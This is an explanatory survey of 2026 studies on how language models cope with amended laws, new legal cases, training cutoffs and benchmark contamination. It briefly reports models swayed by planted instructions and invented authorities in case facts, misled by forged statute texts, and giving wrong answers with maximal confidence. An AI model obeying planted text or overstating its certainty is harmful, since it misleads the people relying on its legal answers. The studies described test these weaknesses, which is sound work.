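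Metamorphic testing has two limits. A model can pass with two wrong answers, for instance by raising a sentence from one year to two when it should rise from three years to five. The tester also has to know which way the answer should change, which is usually clear for an amendment, but no one could have known it for the fast electric bicycle.

### Answers that change too easily

Some models have the opposite fault. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) edited the facts of Chinese criminal cases but left the statutes unchanged. Some edits should change which statutes apply, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one or moving a sum of money across a legal threshold. Others should make no difference, such as rewording the facts or adding a reference to a statute that does not apply.

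GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer when it should, but only 0.06 for keeping its answer when the researchers added misleading material that should have made no difference. The researchers' own system, which checks a language model's proposals with a logic program, scored 0.84 and 0.26 on the same two measures.

The first score is generous because it counts any change of answer, right or wrong. A model that gave a different answer every time would get 1 on that score and 0 on the stability score, and GPT-5.2 was closer to this than to the ideal. However, it was not changing its answers at random, since it scored 0.69 on a separate measure of naming the correct statutes after an edit. The stability test was also harsh, because some of the additions were invented authorities or direct instructions to reach a certain verdict, and because adding a single statute to the answer may have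 been enough to count as a change.

The models in *LawShift* changed their answers too rarely, and GPT-5.2 changed its too often. These results don't conflict, because the two studies used different models and edited different things. Either kind of test alone would have made one of these faults look like a strength.

### Which version of the law applies

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened, even if they decide the case years later. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a court in 2023 might still have to use the older law for a guarantee given in 2016. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old law and half under the Code. They gave samples of the facts and claims to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and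 Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model earned credit for a provision only if it also chose the right version of the law.

All nine models scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the Code applied and below 0.25 when the older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the Code to a case that the older law governed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models tended to repeat old patterns.

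The models knew about the older law but often failed to use that knowledge, like the models that noticed a missing fact and answered anyway. In separate quizzes, they correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute in 88% to 100% of cases. They also got more than 80% of questions right about when each law applies. A short hint in the prompt about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from under 0.15 to about 0.50.

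Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) found a similar gap in Korea with *CALRK-Bench*. Each of their 100 questions on timing summarises a judgment and describes a later change in the law. The model must choose which of four combinations of dates for the act and the trial would lead to the same result, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model and reasoning effort | Earlier rule applies | Later rule applies |
|---|---|---|
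| GPT-5, minimal | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, low | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-5, high | 49% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 5%, far below chance, so it was consistently choosing a wrong option rather than guessing. More reasoning removed much of the gap for GPT-5 and most of it for Gemini. Some of the remaining gap may be due to difficulty rather than bias, because questions about the earlier rule more often require the model to consider both dates together. Only eight of the 100 questions concern amended statutes, and the rest involve courts striking down a law or overturning a precedent. All the models in the table now have stronger successors.

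Jung and colleagues also asked models why a judgment had changed. The cause could be a new legal text, a reversed precedent, a shift in social values or a change in the facts of the world, such as a new technology. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 recognised 94% of the changes caused by facts but only 24% of those caused by a reversed precedent. It chose the factual explanation too often. A model that does this could mistake a change in the rule for a change in the world, and then apply the wrong reason to the next case.

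### An audit of Indian contract law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, report that models keep applying the old law. They put 60 cases to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI in early 2026. Ten of these concerned a 2018 amendment that made courts much readier to order people to carry out their contracts. Before the amendment, such orders were at the judge's discretion. ChatGPT got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. They suggest that the many judgments from before the amendment outweigh the newer statute in the models' training, though they acknowledge that their method can't establish the cause.

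The results support this idea only weakly. Together, the three systems answered 27, 26, 24, 24, 21 and 18 out of 30 cases correctly in the six groups, so scores were already falling across the first five, which had nothing to do with the amendment. Each system got one fewer case right in the last group than in the fifth, which covered damages and enforcement. The last group may have been harder for other reasons, and with ten cases per group, a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

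Some errors did not come from the old law. In one case, a seller breaks a contract and the buyer immediately pays someone else to do the job, without notifying the seller. The amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice before the buyer can recover that cost. Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, described a seven-day period that is in neither version of the law.

In the audit, Meta AI got 19 of the 60 cases wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on all 19. Perplexity did the same on nine of its 14 errors, and ChatGPT on four of its seven. One of Meta AI's errors concerned whether the amendment applies to contracts made before 2018. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but withdrew the ruling in 2024, leaving the question open. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10. The prompt probably encouraged this,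 because it told each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

Neither the Indian nor the Chinese study counted how often each version of the law occurs in the training data, so whether models favour the more common version remains untested. Such a preference could reconcile the two results, because a great deal of text about China's Civil Code was available by 2026, whereas Indian courts had been deciding contract cases under the older approach for more than a century. It would also fit GPT-4's tendency to fall back on base 10. However, the Indian evidence may not need explaining.

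### What the wrong version costs

A benchmark built from old judgments will contain wrong answers if it is marked against today's law. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. For the Supreme Court the share was 67.1%. In their own earlier benchmark, written against the statutes of 2024, 2.3% of the citations were out of date two years later.

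They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in at least some of their reference answers, but only nine record which version they cite. One of the 53, the Chinese benchmark of Huang and colleagues, gives no credit for the right provision in the wrong version, so the paper's statement that none grades a model on the version is slightly too strong. But such tests are rare, and most reported scores do not show whether a model can tell one version from another.

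In one of the Thai cases, an insured woman died without a husband, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The 1999 text allowed payment only to the relatives it named, and sisters were not among them. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014. A year later the legislature rewrote the section, and full siblings now come next in line when there are no closer relatives. The same model reasoned soundly from both texts, but it agreed with the court only when it read the 1999 text. When it read the current one, it answered yes, which contradicted the ruling.

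To measure this effect on a larger scale, Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on 1,670 cases. They gave each model the sections of law the court had relied on, once in the version in force at the time and once in the current version. Three other language models graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use, which covers both the verdict and the reasoning.

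| What happened to the law after the decision | Cases | Points lost by reading the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| The rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| The legislature repealed the law | 424 | 0.79 |

The second row is a control. One amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a section on dividing property after a divorce. The property is still divided equally, and the models performed as well on the new wording as on the old. By contrast, an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act changed a single cross-reference, which removed a protection for some good-faith buyers. Edits that changed only the wording did not lower performance, whether they were large or small, so the drop comes from the change in the rule and not from unfamiliar phrasing.

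Still, a loss of 0.45 points out of 10 is smaller than the sister's case would suggest. Reading the right version of amended law raised the share of verdicts that agreed with the court only from 57.6% to 59.2%. Those figures include cases where only the wording changed. If the verdicts in those cases were unaffected, the gain where the rule changed was about 3 percentage points. Most of the loss came from weaker reasoning for verdicts that matched the court's anyway, which a test that marked only the verdict would have missed.

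The stronger models in this group generally lost more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law as a whole and 1.35 on repealed law, while some of the weakest lost less than 0.1 on amended law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues explain that the best models base their answers on the text they are given. A model that does this will go wrong if someone gives it the wrong statute, which is a different failure from ignoring an amendment.

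They did not repeat this comparison with the leading commercial models. On 500 of the 1,670 cases, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 when given only the facts, the questions and the date of the decision, and 8.04 when also given the right sections. Around 70% of these cases involve law that has since changed. But using the wrong version usually lowers the score by less than a point, so even a score of 7.40 does not show that the model was recalling the law of the time.

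### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

A legal system can also change in many ways at once. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained small language models on about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions and tested how well they predicted whether a court would grant a claim, dismiss it or grant part of it. One set of decisions dates from 2008 to 2013, before the war, and another from 2022 to 2026, after the full-scale invasion. The table gives the results for the largest general-purpose model, XLM-R Large, on a scale of 0 to 100 that weights the three outcomes equally.

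| Training data | Score on pre-war cases | Score on wartime cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-war decisions | 68.2 | 41.0 |
| Wartime decisions | 68.6 | 59.1 |

The model trained on pre-war decisions lost 27 points when it was tested on wartime cases. A model trained on wartime decisions reached only 59.1 on the same cases, so about 18 points of the loss come from the difference between the two periods. The other 9 come from wartime cases being harder to predict, whatever the training data.

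The model trained on wartime decisions, by contrast, did as well on pre-war cases as the model trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov argues that this is because legal language accumulates. New statutes and procedures join the old ones without replacing most of them, so recent decisions contain much of the older law.

Changed law probably does not explain all of the 18 points either. Ovcharov mentions new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but the data contain no criminal cases. Dismissals also rose from about 22% of the pre-war decisions to a third of the wartime ones, because Ovcharov chose equal numbers of each outcome for the later period. This change in the mix of outcomes, called label shift, can lower a model's score even if the law stays the same. In a smaller version of the model, predictions deteriorated most for dismissals.

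A much simpler method outperformed all of these networks. It weights each word in a decision by how often it occurs there and how rare it is elsewhere, and predicts the outcome from those weights. When trained and tested within the same period, it scored 86.5 on pre-war cases and 69.3 on wartime ones, compared with 67.1 and 58.1 for XLM-R Large. The networks could process only the first 512 word pieces of each text, and they split a typical Ukrainian legal term into three to five pieces. The simpler method used the whole text, and Ovcharov suggests that it picked up phrases that state the outcome, which would mean it was not purely predicting.

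The word-count method scored about 28 points lower on wartime cases than on pre-war ones, almost the same drop as XLM-R Large's. If Ovcharov measured that drop in the same way, the method scored about 59 on wartime cases after training on pre-war ones. Training on wartime decisions would then have recovered only 11 of the 28 points, and the other 17 would be due to the wartime cases being harder.

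## Tests built from questions newer than the model

Ovcharov's wartime cases were harder as well as newer. Scores on older questions can mislead too, because a model may remember the answers. Researchers have tried several ways to find questions whose answers a model can't have seen.

### Splitting questions at the training cutoff

One test design compares a model's scores on questions of the same type dated before and after its training cutoff. If two models have different cutoffs and each one's score drops at its own cutoff, the likely cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Roberts and colleagues that found this kind of evidence for GPT models on problems from the websites Codeforces and Project Euler.

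The tester has to know the model's training cutoff, which is often blurred. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which their scores fell abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The second drop matches Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025, but the model's knowledge of the almost two years before that drop was already patchier. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a single drop, in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help either. Grok-4 gave November 2023, although it answered questions about most of 2024 well.

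These drops may partly come from refusals to answer, because developers can train a model to decline questions about recent events even when its training data include some information about them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third. Outsiders can search the training data of a few models. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's main training collection for exact passages from documents of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The latest document they found was from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

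In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in 322 programming-contest problems where a program must obtain hidden information by sending queries. For each year, they averaged a model's success rate over all problems released in that year or later. They plotted these averages for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sudden drop for later problems.

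This is weak evidence, because averaging over all problems from a starting year onward makes a sudden drop look gradual. Suppose there are 50 problems from each year from 2020 to 2025, and a model solves 60% of those released before 2024 and 40% of the rest. The average is 53% for problems from 2020 on, then 52%, 50%, 47%, 40% and 40% as the starting year advances. The real drop is 20 points, but the largest fall between consecutive averages is about 7. Separate averages for each year would show the full drop, although each would be based on fewer problems.

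Even level scores on earlier and later problems could mean either that the models memorised little or that the later problems resemble the earlier ones. Contest problems draw on a shared set of techniques, and experts could sort all 322 problems into seven categories.

### Benchmarks that renew their questions

Some benchmarks replace their questions faster than developers can train on them. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, and LiveCodeBench collects new programming-contest problems with their release dates, so testers can select those newer than a given model. Replacing questions makes leaked answers less likely, but scores from different editions are hard to compare because the questions differ. The new questions also tend to follow the format of the old ones.

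Most text written this month resembles text written last year. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 models predicted text published around July 2026. It calculated how far each model could compress the text, since a model that gives each next word piece a high probability can encode a document in few bits. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, could reduce new English fiction to 9.2% of its original size, new mathematics papers to 6.0% and new C++ code to 3.2%. These figures show how much of a new document a model can predict from older ones, but they don't rank the three kinds of text by originality, because code is naturally repetitive.

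The method is easy to repeat because it needs no answer key, but predicting a text is different from judging a case. A new mathematics paper may contain one surprising step among thousands of predictable words, and the average score does not show how the model did on that step. Tan and colleagues also point out that a recent publication date does not guarantee that a test is free of contamination. An article published today may quote a judgment from ten years ago.

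### Forecasting events

No text contains the result of next month's election, so the answer to a question about it cannot leak into a model's training data. ForecastBench uses only questions about events that have not happened yet. Testers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

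Testers must wait for the results, which may take months or years. Asking about past events and telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date is quicker, but it only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on nine models with 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, 201 about events before all the models' cutoffs and 276 about events after them. The models did better on the first group, and telling them to use only what was known before January 2023 removed 48% of the difference. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem, since about 98% of it contained no reference to anything later than the permitted date.

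The later questions might have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but, by their dating, before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. This comparison is more convincing because it holds the questions fixed, but it involves only two models, and their cutoffs may be imprecise. It still suggests that asking a model to pretend nobody has answered an old legal question does not make the question new to the model.

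A model can score above chance even when it doesn't know the answer. In a study of temporal contamination, Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the name of a past quarter and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2%. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so random guessing gives 0.5. A small model trained only on text from before 2012 scored 0.64 overall, and 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, whose results it could not have known. It apparently beat chance on those later quarters by using general associations with dates.

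Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six clearly outperformed a series of small models, each trained only on text from before the year in question. But after the researchers corrected for making seven comparisons, none clearly outperformed a small model trained on text up to 2024. Comparing the seven with chance would therefore have overstated how much they remembered.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether such memory improves real forecasts. They used language models to read central-bank documents and added the models' readings to a statistical forecast of economic growth. Forecast errors ranged from 3.4% smaller to 0.9% larger with models that could have seen the outcomes than with models that could not. With 150 forecasts, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more. A forecasting test may therefore fail to detect contamination even if it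 affects accuracy.

The answer to a forecasting question is always unknown when the question is asked, but the type of question may be very familiar. A model can often predict whether a government will lose an election by knowing how often governments lose. Events also eventually settle forecasts, but they can't settle whether milk from a milk bank ought to create kinship.

### Invented future facts

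In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) invented events instead of waiting for new ones. They extracted rules from about 1.6 million dated facts in the database YAGO, such as people joining and leaving organisations. They used these rules to generate 4,209 facts for 2026, such as a footballer joining the Belgian club Westerlo on 11 January. A language model turned the facts into short news items, and a second system had to extract who did what, and when. They called the dataset YAGO 2026.

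The system scored 70.1 out of 100 on single invented facts and 72.9 on real facts from 2022. When each text contained several facts, the scores were 84.3 and 85.3. A language model without the rest of the system scored 67.9 on the real facts, 65.9 when the researchers changed only the year to 2026, and 61.9 on the invented facts. Changing the year accounted for about a third of the six-point gap between real and invented facts. Amalvy and Huang attribute the rest to the model not having seen the invented facts, but some of them may also have been implausible, since the rules were only moderately good at predicting real events.

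The design ensures that a model has not read the facts before, but the task itself is not new, because the answer is in the text and the facts follow patterns from earlier years. The guarantee weakens with time, because a model trained in 2027 may know what the people in the dataset really did in 2026. The experiment used Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which are small or old by current standards.

### Games without instructions

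ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI competitions, tries to make the task unfamiliar. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player has to discover by trial what the cells represent, what each action does and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means doing at least as well as those people on every level. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

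Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The best verified score was 7.78% by July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while a provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

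| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ by about 30 points or more for the same model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol, from keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long histories. The model's parameters were the same either way, so gaps in its training data cannot explain the difference. A tester who saw only the lower score might have blamed the newness of the games, but much of the problem was that the model had lost track of its earlier reasoning.

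ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that models can work out unfamiliar rules. But a player in a game sees the result of every move, so a wrong guess about the rules wastes a few actions and the next screen helps correct it. A mufti who misjudges the reason behind a ruling gets no such correction.

A type of puzzle also becomes less novel once developers have studied it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% in the competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. A year later, the top score was 91%. The foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

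### Open mathematical problems

AI models now answer mathematical questions that nobody had answered before, which they could not do if they only repeated their training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Both problems had been open for decades, so no training text contained a proof of either.

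The cycle double cover conjecture, the easier of the two to state, concerns networks of points joined by lines. A loop is a route along the lines that returns to its start without passing through any other point twice. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut one part of the network off from another, so no loop can contain it. The conjecture is that for every network without bridges, one can list loops, with repeats allowed, so that each line lies on exactly two of them.

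The edges of a cube form such a network, with 8 points and 12 lines. Going round each of the six faces gives six loops of four lines, and every line is in exactly two loops. The same method works for any network without bridges that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, because each line then separates two regions. But many networks cannot be drawn that way, so they have no regions to go round.

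Checking a list of loops for one network only requires counting. But there are infinitely many networks without bridges, so no number of successful examples could have proved the conjecture. A proof has to cover all of them, including those nobody has drawn.

These two results show that a model's answers can go beyond its training data, but they don't refute the narrower argument that past data alone may leave a new case undecided. The axioms and definitions of mathematics already determined whether the cycle double cover conjecture was true, although nobody had worked out how. If a legislature never decided what licences were for, no such premises determine whether a fast electric bicycle needs one.

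In one sense, every proof only combines known methods, including the best human ones, since each step must follow from something already accepted. Critics who say this of the models could make the more specific claim that models have not introduced concepts that other mathematicians go on to use, though that will take years to judge. The distinction between combining methods and introducing concepts may matter less than it seems for newly arising legal cases. Jurists answered many nawazil by combining familiar principles in new ways, and a model that could do this reliably would be very useful.

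Another advantage of mathematics is that a computer can check a proof. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A proof checker will pick out the successful attempts, so the person running the system never has to read the failures. Someone must still confirm that the statement in the checker's language means what mathematicians intended.

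Suppose the 5,000 attempts are legal arguments, five of them are sound, and a reviewer accepts every sound argument but also 1% of the unsound ones. The reviewer will accept about 50 unsound arguments, so only about 9% of the accepted arguments will be sound. More attempts would not improve this percentage. Taking the most common answer doesn't solve the problem either, because the attempts may share the same mistake. Some parts of legal work can be checked exactly, such as the arithmetic of inheritance shares. But a court may take years to rule on a new question, and ethics has no final authority. Success on open mathematical problems is therefore a poor guide to how often a single legal or ethical answer will be right.

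### A design for new legal and ethical cases

A better test for such cases would compare each new question with a familiar one that is otherwise as similar as possible. *InteractBench* makes a similarly close comparison on 150 problems. GPT-5.2 succeeded 51% of the time when its program had to query for hidden information and 77% when the program received that information at the start. The underlying problems were the same, so the need to query explains the difference. A legal question can't have both an old and a new version, so the tester has to find a familiar question that closely matches the new one.

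Suppose a company starts selling infant milk made in a laboratory from a donor's cells, and no jurist has yet ruled on whether it creates milk-kinship. A tester could pair this question with the familiar one about milk banks, on which jurists have published many opinions. Both questions concern the same rule and involve a donor the family may never meet. Before using the pair, the tester should search older texts for discussions of laboratory-grown milk, because the question may be older than the product. The tester must also use a version of the model from before the question arose and turn off its search tool.

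Several experts would then rule on both questions without seeing each other's answers or the model's. If they disagree for good reasons, the answer key should include each defensible ruling. But accepting more answers makes a question easier to guess. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time if the key accepts one of them and 50% if it accepts two, so the paired question should allow the same number of defensible answers. Graders should mark the reasons separately, checking, for instance, whether the answer identifies the competing accounts of why nursing creates kinship and explains how the ruling depends on them. Abstention needs its own score, with a stated penalty for wrong answers.

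Suppose that a model answers 200 pairs and gets 85% of the familiar questions right (170) and 70% of the new ones (140). The gap is 15 percentage points. Its uncertainty depends on how often the model gets only one question of a pair right. Let b be the number of pairs where it gets only the familiar question right, c the number where it gets only the new one right, and n the number of pairs. The standard error of the gap is

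√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n}

The two scores imply that b − c = 30, but not what b and c are.

| Relation between the two answers in a pair | b | c | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success on a new question comes with a success on its match | 30 | 0 | 10 to 20 points |
| The two answers are independent | 51 | 21 | 7 to 23 points |
| Every failure on a familiar question comes with a success on its match | 60 | 30 | 6 to 24 points |

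Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap in any of the three cases. This conclusion assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the cases of interest, that the experts' answer key is correct, and that the pairs' results are independent. The last assumption can easily fail. If the 200 pairs cover 20 new technologies, with ten pairs each, a model that misunderstands one technology may get several questions about it wrong. If the gaps in pairs about the same technology have a correlation of 0.2, the middle interval widens to about 1.5 to 28.5 points.

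The calculation also assumes that the two sets of questions are equally difficult apart from their newness. A second panel of experts, who did not write the answer key, could help to check this. If they scored 90% on the familiar questions and 84% on the new ones, their gap would be 6 points, 9 points smaller than the model's. But the experts' scores are uncertain too, and if each question received one expert answer and all the answers were independent, the interval for that 9-point difference would run from about −1 to 19. Two hundred pairs would then be enough to show that the model does worse on new questions, but not that newness affects it more than it affects people.

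Detecting smaller effects takes many more cases. With independent answers and similar scores, detecting a 5-point gap with 80% probability would take about 1,100 pairs. Finding that many new cases would be hard, and each set can test newness only once, because later models may train on the experts' published rulings.

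## What improves answers on new cases

Once experts publish a ruling on a new case, developers can train later models on it and users can give it to existing ones. Retraining and retrieval both rely on an existing answer, so they suit amended laws and recent events but not cases that nobody has decided.

### Supplying the current rule

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to a model's input. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had their 13 open-weight models search either the current Thai statutes or those in force when the court decided. Searching the statutes in force instead of the current ones raised scores by 0.11 points out of 10 on amended law as a whole and by 0.47 on repealed law. These gains were about half as large as those from giving the models the version in force directly, which were 0.25 and 0.79.

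Search fell short partly because it found the court's sections only 48% of the time, even in the collection with the right versions, and partly because some models rarely searched. Muse Glimmer 30B, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on repealed law, while models that never searched gained nothing.

In a wider comparison of 33 models, a search tool raised 27 scores by between 0.21 and 2.60 points and slightly lowered the other six, though four of those six models never used it. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose only from 7.40 to 7.78, because the model had already learned much of Thai law. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose from 3.79 to 6.39, about what it scored when the researchers gave it the right sections, so its remaining errors probably came from applying the law rather than finding it. Even with the right sections in the prompt, only 72% to 92% of commercial models' answers agreed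 with the court.

The experiment did not test whether models can choose the right version of a statute, because the researchers' software filtered the statutes by date. In the German study by Prior and colleagues, models searched the open web and often applied current law to older cases. A search tool for lawyers therefore needs dated versions of each law and a way to establish which date matters.

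A user can also add worked examples to the prompt. They helped GPT-4 a great deal with addition in base 9, but Elmahjub and colleagues found that only two of their nine models improved by more than 1% on questions of Islamic law. An example can show a model how to carry out a procedure, but it doesn't supply the contents of a different book.

### When the supplied text is wrong

A model that relies on retrieved text will also rely on bad text. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about links between EU laws, such as one act repealing another or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the two laws in the prompt, and then with altered copies of those laws. The altered copies had different details, such as dates or scope, that pointed to a wrong option without stating it. The prompt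 allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model | From memory | With correct texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
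| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

With the altered texts, most of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On about half of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B could answer correctly from memory but gave a wrong answer with the altered texts. A few alterations caused much of the drop in accuracy. With a fifth of the passages altered, GPT-OSS 20B was right only about 36% of the time.

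The table only loosely supports the conclusion by Molfetta and colleagues that larger models follow false authority more. Qwen3 8B was misled slightly less than Qwen3 4B, the two GPT-OSS models were almost level, and the other comparisons are between different model families. Llama was misled least but also gained least from the correct texts, so it may be less influenced by whatever is in the prompt. On a medical test of the same design, four of the seven models scored lower with altered texts than they did on the legal test, although the researchers present the weakness as most acute in law.

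A model should often rely on the supplied text. If a legislature amends a law after the training cutoff, the model should use the new text rather than its memory. But a consistent forgery looks much like an amendment. A lawyer would check the official journal to tell them apart. A retrieval system can do something similar by drawing only on verified sources and comparing copies, which makes whoever maintains the collection responsible for much of the checking. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at spotting alterations.

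Retrieval can mislead a model when no rule covers the new case. A search for a ruling on the first milk bank would have returned older texts about wet nurses. A jurist could reason by analogy from those texts, but a model that relies too heavily on retrieved text might present them as the answer.

### Retraining on recent decisions

Developers can also train a model further on recent material. Ovcharov did this with the Ukrainian court decisions, using three periods: before the war, 2014 to 2021, and since the full-scale invasion of 2022. The table gives the scores of XLM-R Large.

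| Training | Pre-war cases | Wartime cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-war decisions only | 68.2 | 41.0 |
| Wartime decisions only | 68.6 | 59.1 |
| All three periods, in date order | 71.9 | 60.6 |
| All three periods, in reverse order | 73.8 | 49.9 |

As the model trained on decisions from oldest to newest, its wartime score rose by 19.0 points, and a smaller version's rose by 16.5. Neither got worse on pre-war cases. When trained in reverse order, the two models lost 12.2 and 14.3 points on wartime cases as they moved to older decisions, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

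Most of the benefit seems to come from simply including wartime decisions in training. Training in date order beat training on wartime decisions alone by only 1.5 points on wartime cases and by 2.5 points on average across all three periods (66.5 against 64.0). These differences come from one or two runs for each order, and a model that had first trained on a large collection of legal texts lost 5.6 points on pre-war cases even in date order. The safest conclusion is that developers should not train on the oldest data last.

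Adding court decisions from another country did not make up for a lack of recent ones. Ovcharov trained the smaller model on Swiss judgments first, which raised its scores on Ukrainian cases by 3 to 10 points. But after training on pre-war Ukrainian decisions, the model still scored 21 points lower on wartime cases than on pre-war ones, about the same gap as without the Swiss data.

Retraining helps with changed rules and later events, but it needs decided cases to learn from, so the first people to go to court under a new law don't benefit. The experiment also used small networks, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

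### Why a reason can reach further than examples

Suppose the licensing office adds a sentence to its record of 1,000 decisions, saying that it requires licences because fast machines injure pedestrians. The "petrol" rule still fits every decision but not this reason, which implies that the fast electric bicycle needs a licence. The reason also applies to kinds of machine the office has never seen, such as hydrogen-powered ones.

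The office's reason for requiring licences is extra information. Only someone who knows that reason, or has the authority to decide it, can supply it. The reason may also leave some cases unresolved. For example, a delivery robot that weighs 300 kg and travels at 15 km/h is slow, but it could still injure someone.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, produced the same effect in a language model. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats expressing these preferences. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions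 on economic and cultural questions. Because the chats were identical, the difference came from the explanations in the earlier documents.

### Written principles for AI models

AI companies now publish documents that combine rules for their models with reasons. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the purpose as good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Model Spec still sets firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for conflicting instructions, but drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

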